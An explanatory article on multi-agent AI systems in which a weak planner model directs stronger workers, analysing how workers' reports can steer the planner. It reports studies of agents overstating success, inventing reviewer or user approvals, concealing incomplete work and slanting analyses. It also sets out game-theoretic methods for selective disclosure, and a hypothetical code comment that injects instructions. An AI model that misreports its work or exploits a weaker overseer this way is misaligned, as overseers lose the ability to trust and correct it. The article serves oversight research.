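# Strong worker models steering a weak planner through their reports

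## Planners, workers and the reports between them

Many AI systems for long tasks use several language models. One model, the planner, splits a goal into subtasks, assigns them and decides what happens next. The others, the workers, each carry out a subtask and send back a report with results, a summary, files and often a recommendation. Developers also call the planner an orchestrator and the workers subagents.

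The planner is usually the stronger model. Anthropic's tutorial *Orchestrator workers* (2024) suggests using a large model from its Claude family to plan and a small one to do the work. Since late 2025, however, several developers have put a small model in charge of much stronger ones. "Weak" and "strong" here refer only to capability on the tasks in question, not to trustworthiness. The difficulty with a weak planner is that its workers may decide the plan through their reports, even though the planner is nominally in control.

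### One cycle

Suppose a company has an old payment program that keeps failing. It asks a planner to choose between repairing and rewriting the program, and then to manage the work. The planner is a small, cheap model that cannot process the whole program, so it assigns subtasks to three workers, all stronger models than itself. One runs the program's tests, another estimates the cost of each option, and the third looks for security holes. Each works alone for an hour or so and sends back a one-page report. The planner reads the reports, picks a plan and assigns new subtasks to match, such as fixing a faulty module. It may revise the plan in response to the next reports, and the cycle repeats until it declares the goal met.

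*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this cycle. Its planner has only two actions. Delegate(Φ) creates a worker from Φ = (I, C, T, M): an instruction, a selection of context, a set of tools and the model that will do the work. Finish(y) ends the run with the answer y. After each delegation the worker returns an observation, usually a concise summary, any relevant files or references, and error messages if something failed. The system adds this observation to the planner's state, which the planner uses to choose its next action. The planner never runs a command or opens a file in the working environment itself, so after the start it learns about that environment only from workers. Other systems let the planner do some of the work, which gives it a little direct evidence.

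Some planners write the whole plan before any worker starts and make no decisions afterwards, so no report can change the plan. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trains a small planner of this kind. Its plan has up to five steps, each naming a subtask, a worker and the earlier answers that worker may read. In a recursive version, the planner reads the last answer and may then write a new plan, so a report can influence what it does next.

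Workers can also influence one another. Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind the Conductor, built a commercial planner called Fugu-Ultra on the same design. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes "orchestration collapse", a failure in which the first worker to act sets a path and the later workers follow it. Fugu-Ultra therefore hides each worker's actions from the others within a plan unless the planner grants access.

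### What the planner does not see

According to Anthropic's guide to subagents in its developer kit, a worker starts with a fresh conversation, and the planner can send it only a written prompt. The worker's tool calls and intermediate results stay in its own conversation, and only its final message goes back to the planner. In the payment example, the planner would read that 31 of 400 tests failed, but it would not see which tests the worker ran twice, what it tried and dropped, or any doubts it noted along the way. The system stores the full transcript in a separate file that a person could read later.

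Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that the point of handing over a side task is often to keep search results, logs and file contents out of the main conversation. A worker may use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. If a worker used 50,000 tokens and returned 1,500, its summary would be 3 percent as long as the text it had read and written.

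The main reason for compressing is that models recall information less accurately as their input grows, an effect that engineers call context rot. Anthropic attributes it partly to the architecture of language models, which relate every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Compressing also saves money, since providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Workers often run in parallel, which saves time, but the planner would lose much of that saving if it read everything they had read.

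In these systems, the worker mostly decides what information the planner can do without. The planner can request particular figures or files, but only if it knows they exist.

### Why put a weaker model on top

The most common reason for having a weak planner direct stronger workers is cost. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) treats cost and capability as equally important, and calls it wasteful to run an enormous model on a simple lookup. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter planner, small by current standards, to direct models as strong as GPT-5. They rewarded it for solving the task and respecting the user's preferences among tools, and penalised it for the money and time it spent. On one tool-use benchmark, the trained planner called a large model in only about 40 percent of its steps.

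Speed is a related motive. The faster of Sakana AI's first two Fugu planners writes no instructions. Instead, a small added layer uses the planner's internal state to pick a worker. This is quick enough that the user waits about as long as they would for a direct call to a leading model.

A small model also needs little training to coordinate workers. Nielsen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter planner with 960 problems and 200 rounds of training. The strongest workers are often other companies' closed models, which a developer can call but not retrain, so the planner is the part left to improve. Planners trained this way have outperformed each of their workers on several benchmarks. The training seems to matter a good deal. When Su and colleagues prompted an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model to act as planner without training it for the role, it relied heavily on GPT-5 regardless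 of cost. GPT-5 in the same role passed most of its work to the smaller GPT-5-mini. A planner can therefore favour certain workers before it reads any reports.

Safety is another reason to use a weak planner, though it is more of a hope, and the developers above argue from cost, speed and scores. A weaker model may be less able to pursue a hidden aim, and people can test it more thoroughly. If it makes the decisions, they have a fairly simple decision-maker to inspect. This is a reasonable argument about the planner's own conduct, but a planner with no bad intentions can still act on a slanted report.

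A related design does not divide the task into subtasks. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a cheaper Claude model runs the whole task and consults a stronger one on hard decisions. The stronger model replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically in 400 to 700 tokens. One such pairing scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a programming benchmark than the cheaper model alone and cost 11.9 percent less per task. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* recommends consulting the advisor before the cheaper model commits to an approach, so the advice directly concerns the plan. But the advisor uses no tools and receives the full conversation, so it has no private evidence to leave out. Any undue influence would have to come from its greater skill, whereas workers in a planner-worker system have both greater skill and private evidence.

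### The planner decides, the workers know

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes managing subagents as a principal–agent problem "under information and capability asymmetry". In economics, this problem arises when a principal, such as an owner, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and may have aims of their own. *ClawArena-Team* is a benchmark of 41 scenarios that tests how well a model runs a team. The model in charge can read only text and open only some of the files, so it must send images and recordings to workers and combine what they return. It can fail even if it passes on correct reports unchanged, because the benchmark scores only the combined answer.

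The workers in that benchmark are small models, weaker than most of the planners they serve, but they can see or hear material that the planner cannot. A weak planner directing strong workers faces a harder version of the problem, because even with the raw test logs of the payment program, it might not be able to tell a deep fault from a trivial one.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) attributes the information gap to the basic structure of delegation, in which each worker produces an output from its own local context and the principal observes and combines the outputs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that in human organisations, an agent with different motivations may withhold information or put its own priorities first. It also raises the opposite possibility, that a worker may be so eager to please that it hesitates to challenge a bad request.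 If the planner's prompt suggests that a rewrite is likely, for example, the workers may recommend one because the planner seemed to want it.

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The planner always has formal authority, but how much real authority it has depends on whether it can tell a sound report from a slanted one.

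### What counts as steering

A worker steers the planner when its reports lead the planner to choose a different plan from the one it would choose if it knew and understood what the worker knows. The definition includes understanding because a log is of little use to a planner that cannot interpret it.

Suppose that 27 of the 31 failed tests are in a single module that handles dates, with one each in four other modules, and that repair is the better plan once the cost and security findings are taken into account. The test worker reports that 31 tests failed across five modules. This is true, but it makes the whole program sound faulty, so the planner chooses to rewrite. The report has steered the planner, though the worker need not have intended this. The worker may have a lean, a systematic tendency to write reports that favour one plan.

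Honest advice changes plans too. If the planner were about to order a rewrite and the worker explained that one module caused nearly all the failures, the planner would rightly switch to repair. Reports are meant to influence the planner, so the fact that it often follows its workers does not show that they are steering it. The test is whether a report moves the planner toward or away from the choice that full knowledge would support.

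Ordinary error also differs from steering. The test machine's clock might be wrong, causing sound code to fail, and the worker might not notice. A planner that knew everything the worker knew would make the same mistake. Slips in writing up a report are harder to distinguish from steering, because a forgotten line can misdirect a decision just as a slanted one can. Over many runs, though, random slips should favor different sides, while slanted reports consistently favor the same one.

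A worker can also steer the planner while doing exactly what it was asked, and permissions do not prevent this. Permissions can prevent some disobedience. If a security worker is asked to inspect the encryption code, for example, the planner can stop it from rewriting the code by withholding permission to edit files, or can often find the edits afterwards in the record of changes. Planners are not careful with permissions at present, though. In Xiong and colleagues' tests of twelve models, workers under even the best planner opened, on average, just under half of the files it had granted them.

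The definition can be hard to apply. An experimenter can give the planner the worker's full transcript and see whether the planner changes its choice, but a weak planner may misread the transcript. A reliable test needs either a task whose best plan is already known or a more capable reader to stand in for the informed planner.

### Short tasks and long projects

One response to these worries is to use short-horizon, or myopic, workers, which are models trained or built to optimize only for their current task or episode. Such a worker has no incentive to accept a worse result today to gain influence over a project next month. However, the planner's loop still gives the overall system a long horizon.

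In a January 2026 demonstration, Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, set its agents to build a web browser from scratch. They ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. A second project, which moved Cursor's own code from one software framework to another, took more than three weeks. Willison (2026) summarises the method in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and at the end of each cycle another model judged whether the project was complete. Fortune (2026) compared the arrangement, which coordinated hundreds of agents, to a software team. A worker in such a system can stop after its one task while the project continues for weeks.

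Small biases in workers' reports can therefore add up even if no worker plans ahead. If each worker describes the old payment code a little more harshly than the evidence warrants, the planner may approve rewriting one module, then a second to fit the first, and eventually approve a complete rewrite that it would have rejected at the outset.

A worker's short memory also doesn't imply a short horizon. Even if a worker starts each task with a fresh conversation, a model with a settled preference for rewriting would bring that preference to every one. Some workers can also draw on earlier work. Anthropic's developer kit can resume a worker with its full history, and Fugu-Ultra lets workers see tool calls from earlier plans in the same conversation.

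Reports can steer a planner in three ways. In selective reporting, a worker sways the planner by choosing which true results to include, as with the 31 failures. In a persuasive summary, the worker may leave nothing out, but it argues for one plan more skilfully than the planner can check. In coordination across subtasks, the reports on tests, cost and security all favour the same plan, whether through collusion or a shared habit, and the planner mistakes their agreement for independent confirmation.

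## Why a worker's report may favour one plan

A worker can write reports that favour a rewrite even if it has no stake in the payment program. The bias can come from its training, a tendency to push towards finishing the task, a preference for work it does well, or an attacker. It can also come from a hidden long-term aim, the only one of these five causes that requires the worker to have a goal beyond its current task.

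### Where a lean comes from

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees little more than the final report, it may reward a convincing account of the work as highly as the work itself. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, offer this as one explanation for agents that claim work they have not done. Another is that the training tasks were so easy that the model always did what it reported. Training then never distinguished doing the work from claiming it, and the model makes false claims only on harder tasks. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

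Graders can favour certain plans as well as claims of success. Suppose graders who cannot run the code give higher marks to firm recommendations. "Rewrite the program" sounds firmer than "fix the date module, then look again", so a model trained on those marks might recommend rewrites too often, even if it doesn't think about approval while writing.

An urge to finish the task can also distort a report. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes how Anthropic's Opus 4.5 skipped parts of large tasks and then presented the tasks as complete. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, so it could have given an accurate report. Greenblatt suspects the cause is habits learned in training rather than deliberate sabotage. His evidence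 is personal experience, mostly with two models that Anthropic has since superseded, on tasks harder than those most people set.

A worker can also finish by declaring that a task can't be done. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system that sees only the status a worker returns, such as "done", "blocked" or "infeasible". A false "infeasible" can end the project's present course, because the system treats infeasibility as a possible reason to change the objective or the design, whereas a false "done" keeps the project on that course. In the payment example, a worker that gives up on the date module and calls repair infeasible has supplied most of the argument for a rewrite.

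A worker may also favour the kind of work it does well. If it writes new code easily but struggles to trace old code, it may overestimate how much work a repair would take. If the same model will do the work, its skills are relevant and it should tell the planner about them. They bias the report when the worker presents its own difficulty as a fact about the program, for example by calling the code unmaintainable. There is little direct evidence for this. The closest is Greenblatt's observation that models tended to skip the parts they were more likely to get wrong.

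An attacker could give a worker a goal without changing the model. For example, a comment hidden in the old code might instruct any AI that reads it to recommend replacing the payment module with a particular company's product. This would work even if the worker followed the comment only while writing one report. An attacker who tampered with training data could create a longer-lasting bias.

Finally, a model might hide an aim that extends beyond the task. A model that aimed to make the company depend on it, for instance, might favour a rewrite that left no human familiar with the code. Anthropic has published simulated cases of what it calls agentic misalignment, which it presents as early warning signs rather than real incidents. There is much less evidence of hidden aims in ordinary use than of overstated success.

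### What a short horizon removes

A training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", helps separate the effects of a long horizon from the rest. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a series of actions that its designer would reject if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action that maximizes

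reward now + expected future rewards.

MONA drops the future rewards and trains the model to maximize

r<sup>I</sup> + r<sup>A</sup>,

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The model can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

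In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that the system scored with those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding step easy. The MONA-trained model scored lower in training but did better on thorough held-out tests. By the same logic, MONA would give a worker no incentive to recommend a rewrite today just because it would make next week's tasks easier.

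A model trained with MONA still has an incentive to mislead within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such a model has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It can therefore gain by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. A worker can do this in one report. The planner does not usually train its workers, but a worker that learned to win over an overseer may write its reports to win over the planner too.

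Another of their experiments comes close to a worker steering a planner. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this. The researchers then gave each rewritten application to a second model, which they did not train, and based the approval score instead on how well that model's decision turned out. The first model again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though it was still optimizing only one step.

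A short horizon therefore offers little protection if developers reward workers for the results of the planner's decisions, since a worker can influence those results through a single report. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces another of the MONA experiments, notes that a short-horizon agent can still learn a hack that pays off immediately. MONA also does not remove preferences that a model acquired elsewhere or stop an attacker's instructions from working.

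Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. An hour's work by a stronger model, reported in one page, may be too large a step for a weak planner to evaluate. They also consider letting a more powerful predictor approve steps, but the overseer would then have a principal–agent problem with the predictor. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because it may reduce performance to avoid risks that are still limited.

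### Overstated success in real coding sessions

The best evidence that reports are slanted in ordinary use concerns overstated success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

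Under Transluce's definition, an agent oversells if a reasonable user who read only its messages would think the work materially better, more complete or more verified than the transcript supports. Overselling need not be intentional, but an accurate statement must have been easy to make. A grading model, Opus 5, listed the agent's claims and compared each with the transcript. It counted a claim as overselling if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent claimed to have verified something it had never checked. A caveat excused the claim only if it named the specific gap.

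The grader called a case severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued the other side of each severe case and decided whether the verdict should stand. The results differed greatly between the two sets of sessions:

| Sessions | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (4,788) | 34.7% | 1.8% |
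| Transluce's own (3,627) | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The study's headline figure of about 2 percent for severe cases thus applies only to SWE-chat. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar overall rate in a separate study of that dataset, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 reports by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them.

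Some agents in Transluce's study falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reported that a review had passed while it was still running, or invented a human's approval. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a choice each time and recorded it in a file that later agents were supposed to treat as settled. A planner would be especially vulnerable to such claims because it relies on approvals and recorded decisions to avoid inspecting the work itself.

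The study did not test how a model would respond to these messages, so it can't show how often such claims would mislead a model planner. It judged them by whether they would mislead a reasonable human user, and many of the users could run the program or challenge the agent. It also did not test whether the claims changed anyone's plan, or look for a preference between plans. A claim like "the tests pass" mostly favours continuing whatever the agent is already doing, so if the planner had begun with repairs, overselling would favour repair. Transluce found misleading omissions harder to detect than false statements.

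Smyth and colleagues tested a setup closer to a planner with workers. For their benchmark, they had agents review a set of files and compared each final report with a record of what the agent had read. Across twelve models, agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. In a further experiment, they required six models to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents. More runs then covered every file, but when gaps remained, 83 to 100 percent of the final reports did not disclose them, depending on the model.

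More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews, so a planner should not assume that a stronger worker will be more honest. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, so their rates probably overstate the problem in routine work. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", which suggests that even a capable planner may accept its workers' claims too readily.

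### How much a planner can believe

A planner that knows a worker favours one plan can allow for this when reading its report, but only up to a point. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this limit. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and can send any advice without penalty. The receiver cannot check the advice, but must make a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. These ranges become wider as the two sides' aims move further apart.

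In the payment example, let x be the right scale of the rewrite, from 0 (repair only) to 1 (replace everything), with every value equally likely beforehand. The worker learns x and the planner chooses a scale a. The planner's loss is (a − x)² and the worker's is (a − x − 0.1)², so the worker's best scale is always 0.1 higher than the planner's.

The planner can't trust an exact figure. If it took figures at face value, a worker that found x = 0.4 would report 0.5. If the planner subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the worker would report 0.6, and so on.

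It can trust a rougher message. Suppose the worker says only whether x is below or above a cut-off t. The planner's best response is the midpoint of that range, either t/2 or (1 + t)/2. A worker that finds x exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred scale, t + 0.1, must lie halfway between the midpoints:

t + 0.1 = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 0.25

This gives t = 0.3. The planner chooses 0.15 if it receives the report "below 0.3" and 0.65 if it receives "above 0.3". If a worker finds x = 0.2, its preferred scale is 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "below 0.3". If it finds x = 0.35, its preferred scale is 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "above 0.3".

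No finer message is credible. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, with a lean of b, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three ranges would have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. A lean of 0.01 allows up to seven ranges, and a lean of 0.04 allows up to four. At 0.25 or more, the planner can't believe anything the worker says.

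The higher ranges are wider because the worker exaggerates upwards. The planner learns more from a report that goes against this bias. For example, "below 0.3" narrows the answer down much more than "above 0.3", which could mean a moderate rewrite or a complete one.

The lean makes this planner's choices less precise, but does not shift them towards rewriting on average. They still average 0.5, the same as the right answers. The planner's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it had no report and always chose 0.5. The worker would also be better off if it could commit to giving the exact figure.

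### When the planner does not know the lean

These results assume that the planner knows the size and direction of the lean and reasons perfectly about what the worker will say. A weak planner may do neither. If the planner takes figures at face value, the worker reports x + 0.1 (or 1, if that is lower) and gets the scale it wants. The worker then has all the real authority, even though the planner formally makes the decision.

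The planner's average loss in this case is only about 0.01, less than the perfect reasoner's 0.031, because it receives a precise figure that is slightly too high. Trusting the worker can therefore do little harm when the lean is small. But nearly all the errors are in the same direction, so they can add up over a long project. They also grow quickly with the lean. At a lean of 0.4, the planner would lose about 0.12 by trusting the worker, which is worse than ignoring it. Unwarranted suspicion also causes losses, because a planner that subtracts 0.1 from an honest worker's figures will rewrite too little.

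A report may sway the planner even if the planner knows it favours one plan. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) uses the term "credulity" for receivers who trust messages too much despite knowing the sender's incentives. When Greenblatt used models to review other models' work, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewers, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

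Current models do not exploit the sender's role as fully as the theory allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight models in that role and told them the lean and the payoffs. Most reported the true value plus the lean, so a receiver that knew the lean could subtract it and recover the truth. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. Models with stronger reasoning could be more strategic when the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium had. They then gave a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the lean. The prompt in this experiment stated the lean as a number, but the size of a lean that comes from training may be unknown.

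The Crawford–Sobel model also assumes that the planner cannot check anything workers report, but workers often report facts that it could check, such as the number of failed tests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts unverifiable advice with "verifiable disclosure", in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Under verifiable disclosure, a worker can favour one plan in its report only by leaving information out.

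## Selective reporting of results

A worker that never writes a false sentence still decides which tests to run, which results to pass on and how to present them. In the payment example, a worker with a lean towards rewriting could send the planner any of these:

| What the worker chooses | What the planner reads | What the planner doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to run | The rewrite passed all 40 speed tests. | The worker never tested refunds, the hardest part to rewrite. |
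| Results to report | Three trial runs of the rewrite succeeded. | The worker made ten trial runs. |
| Baseline | The rewrite is 40 percent faster than the current program. | A repaired program would be 35 percent faster. |
| Order | A security hole comes first. The last line mentions an easy fix. | Nothing is missing, but the planner may give the opening more weight. |
| Level of detail | Repair carries fourteen risks, listed one by one. A rewrite carries "some migration risk". | The migration risk, split up the same way, would fill twenty lines. |
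| Options | A rewrite costs $400,000 and a full repair $350,000. | Repairing only the date module costs $30,000. |

Language models can be very sensitive to the order of a report, which a planner that reasoned perfectly would ignore. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory, a system that automates research from the plan to the finished paper. They asked it to choose four test datasets from a list of twenty, which they randomly reordered for each run. In 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four. A planner with the same habit might favour whichever plan a worker mentioned first.

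Technical choices can determine whether an analysis finds an effect. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no link. Both had to use defensible methods but could choose which people to include, what to adjust for and how to score depression. The first agent found a small link that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0006), while the second found none (p = 0.855). This is a single demonstration with agents told to support opposite conclusions, but a planner that received only one of the reports would have had no obvious reason to discount it.

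### Three passes out of ten

Suppose the worker tests a draft of the rewrite by running a day's payments through it. A sound draft passes each trial with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.5. Before the trials, the planner considers the draft equally likely to be sound or unsound. The worker runs ten trials and reports three passes.

If the planner assumes these were the only trials, each pass multiplies the odds that the rewrite is sound by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Three passes multiply the odds by 1.6³ ≈ 4.1, so the planner's confidence rises from 50 percent to 4.1/5.1, or about 80 percent.

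Now suppose the planner knows that the worker ran ten trials and picked three passes to report. It learns only that at least three trials passed. That happens with probability 0.9999 if the rewrite is sound and 0.945 if it is unsound, so the planner's confidence should be

0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.945) ≈ 0.51.

The report is nearly worthless, because a worker testing an unsound rewrite could almost always have sent it too.

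A more suspicious planner might assume that the worker reported every pass it had. It would then infer that the other seven trials failed, and compare 0.8³ × 0.2⁷ for a sound rewrite with 0.5¹⁰ for an unsound one. Its confidence would fall to 0.7 percent. The same true sentence can therefore support a confidence of 80 percent, 51 percent or less than 1 percent, depending on how the planner believes the worker chose which results to report.

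A full list of the ten results would usually be enough to tell whether the rewrite is sound. Confidence that it is sound would be 87 percent after eight passes, the number expected from a sound rewrite, and 10 percent after five, the number expected from an unsound one.

### What a planner can infer from silence

The suspicious planner's reasoning is the basis of a well-known result in economics, which Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) illustrates the problem with a salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. The customer has to consider why the salesman chose that chart.

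Suppose the worker has given the rewrite a quality score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely beforehand. The worker wants the planner to think as highly of the rewrite as possible. It can show or withhold the score but cannot forge it.

If the planner assumed that a missing score was average, it would estimate 0.5. Any worker with a score above 0.5 would then do better to show it. But if all of those workers show their scores, a missing score must be below 0.5, so the planner should estimate 0.25. Workers with scores above 0.25 now do better to show theirs, which lowers the estimate again. This continues until the planner treats a missing score as zero and every worker with a higher score shows it. Economists call this unravelling. The planner's scepticism is enough to make workers disclose their scores, even if no rule requires it.

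*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives two conditions for the result: disclosure costs nothing, and the reader knows that the sender has the information. Dye showed in 1985 what happens without the second condition. Suppose there is only an even chance that the worker had time to produce a score, and that a worker without one cannot prove it. Let t be the planner's estimate when it sees no score. Workers with scores below t stay silent, alongside those with no score at all. The estimate must equal the average over both groups:

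t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t ≈ 0.41. A worker with a score of 0.3 can hide it and receive an estimate of 0.41, while an honest worker that had no time for the test gets 0.41 instead of 0.5. If 90 percent of workers have a score, t falls to 0.24, because a silent worker is then more likely to be hiding one. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unravelling also fails in several later models when the reader doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more.

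A weak planner is usually in Dye's position. Because it sees only the report, it can't tell a trial that never ran from one that failed and went unreported. It also may not know how many trials an hour's work should include. Asking how many trials the worker ran would help, because the worker could then hide the failures only by lying. But the planner has to think to ask, unless the report has a required field for the number.

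The length limit gives the worker another excuse for omitting results, since a one-page report leaves out nearly everything and a missing result need not look suspicious. The limit acts as a disclosure cost, and in theory such costs don't always protect a sender who stays silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that disclosure can still unravel unless the costs are large enough to outweigh the benefits. The worker can report seven failed trials in one line, so a planner that knew of ten trials should not accept lack of room as an explanation.

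What a missing score implies also depends on which option the worker favours. If the worker favours rewriting, a missing score for the rewrite suggests that it scored poorly, but if the worker favours repair, the rewrite may have scored well.

Finally, the planner has to draw the inference. If it always assumes that a hidden score is average, its estimate stays at 0.5 when the worker reports nothing, so the worker shows only scores above 0.5. The planner's estimate then averages 0.75 for the half of scores that are shown and 0.5 for the half that are hidden, or 0.625 overall, when the true average is 0.5. This planner overrates the rewrite on average, whereas a planner that understood its worker in the Crawford–Sobel model lost precision but was right on average. People in laboratory experiments also tend not to be sceptical enough about what senders withhold.

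### Choosing a test that suits the plan

A worker can also favour a plan through its choice of test, even if it reports the result whatever it is. The standard model of this is Bayesian persuasion, introduced by Kamenica and Gentzkow in 2011. As *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes it, the sender publicly commits to a reporting rule before learning the facts, then sends the message the rule produces from those facts. The receiver updates its beliefs correctly and picks the action that is best for it.

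Suppose the rewrite is the better plan with probability 0.3, and the planner chooses it only if its confidence reaches 0.5. With no report, the planner always repairs. With a fully honest one, it rewrites 30 percent of the time. The worker can double that figure with the following rule: recommend the rewrite whenever it is better, and also 3/7 of the time when it is worse. The chance of a recommendation is

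0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and the chance that a recommended rewrite is really better is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. This just reaches the planner's threshold, so the planner rewrites 60 percent of the time. (The model assumes that ties go the sender's way, and a rate slightly below 3/7 would avoid the tie.) If the worker recommended the rewrite any more often, confidence would fall below 0.5 and the planner would ignore it.

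The planner is never fooled, but it gains nothing, because it makes the right choice 70 percent of the time, the same as if it always repaired. The worker has used all the value of the information to get more rewrites.

Correct reasoning by the planner does limit the worker. The planner's beliefs after the report must average out to its belief beforehand, and here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The worker's maximum chance of getting the rewrite chosen is therefore the prior probability divided by the threshold. If the rewrite were better only 5 percent of the time, the worker could get it chosen at most 10 percent of the time. Similarly, when language models tried to change a small model's stance on contested claims, Cheng and You found that the senders generally gained more if the small model already had medium to high confidence in the claim.

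A worker could carry out the 3/7 rule without writing a recommendation, by running a trial that a better rewrite always passes and a worse one passes 3/7 of the time. Every result it reported would be true and complete, and the bias would come entirely from how lenient the trial was.

This model depends heavily on the assumption that the worker is committed to its rule. A worker that was free to choose after seeing the facts would recommend the rewrite every time, and a planner that knew this would ignore its recommendations. A language model is loosely committed, because its training fixes how it tends to report across thousands of runs. But the planner must also know the rule. An engineer could estimate it by comparing many past recommendations with their outcomes, but a planner that starts without such a record could not. A planner that simply trusted recommendations would choose the rewrite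 every time if the worker always recommended it.

Commitment matters less when the planner chooses between a few plans. In the unravelling argument, the worker disclosed good scores because each small improvement in the planner's estimate benefited it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives conditions under which, when the reader has a finite set of actions, a sender that can only disclose verifiable facts does as well as one that can commit to a reporting rule.

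For example, suppose the planner rewrites only if it expects a score of at least 0.6. If it saw every score, it would rewrite 40 percent of the time. Now suppose every worker with a score of 0.2 or more proves only that its score is at least 0.2. Those scores average 0.6, so the planner rewrites 80 percent of the time. A worker with a score of 0.9 has no reason to be more exact, because it already gets the plan it wants. The planner could prevent this by demanding exact scores and assuming the lowest score each vague claim allows, but again only if it notices what is missing.

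### What AI agents leave out

Agents that analyse data provide the best evidence on selective reporting, because researchers can log every analysis an agent runs and compare them all with the one it reports. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then reported one of the hundred. The experiment covered four questions, with 20 agents on each side of each.

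Agents with opposing beliefs reported different and often opposite conclusions. The gap between the two sides on whether immigration affects support for the welfare state was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection to people's attitudes.

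The logs show that both sides found nearly the same thing in the first round, and that the gap grew as each tried more of the methods that suited its belief. Agents in favour of immigration, for instance, more often measured it by new arrivals, which tended to produce positive effects. At the end, each side picked results that fitted its belief better than its average result in the last round. This selection resembles picking three passes out of ten. The drift in methods is harder to correct than the selection, because even all hundred results would give the planner a slanted collection.

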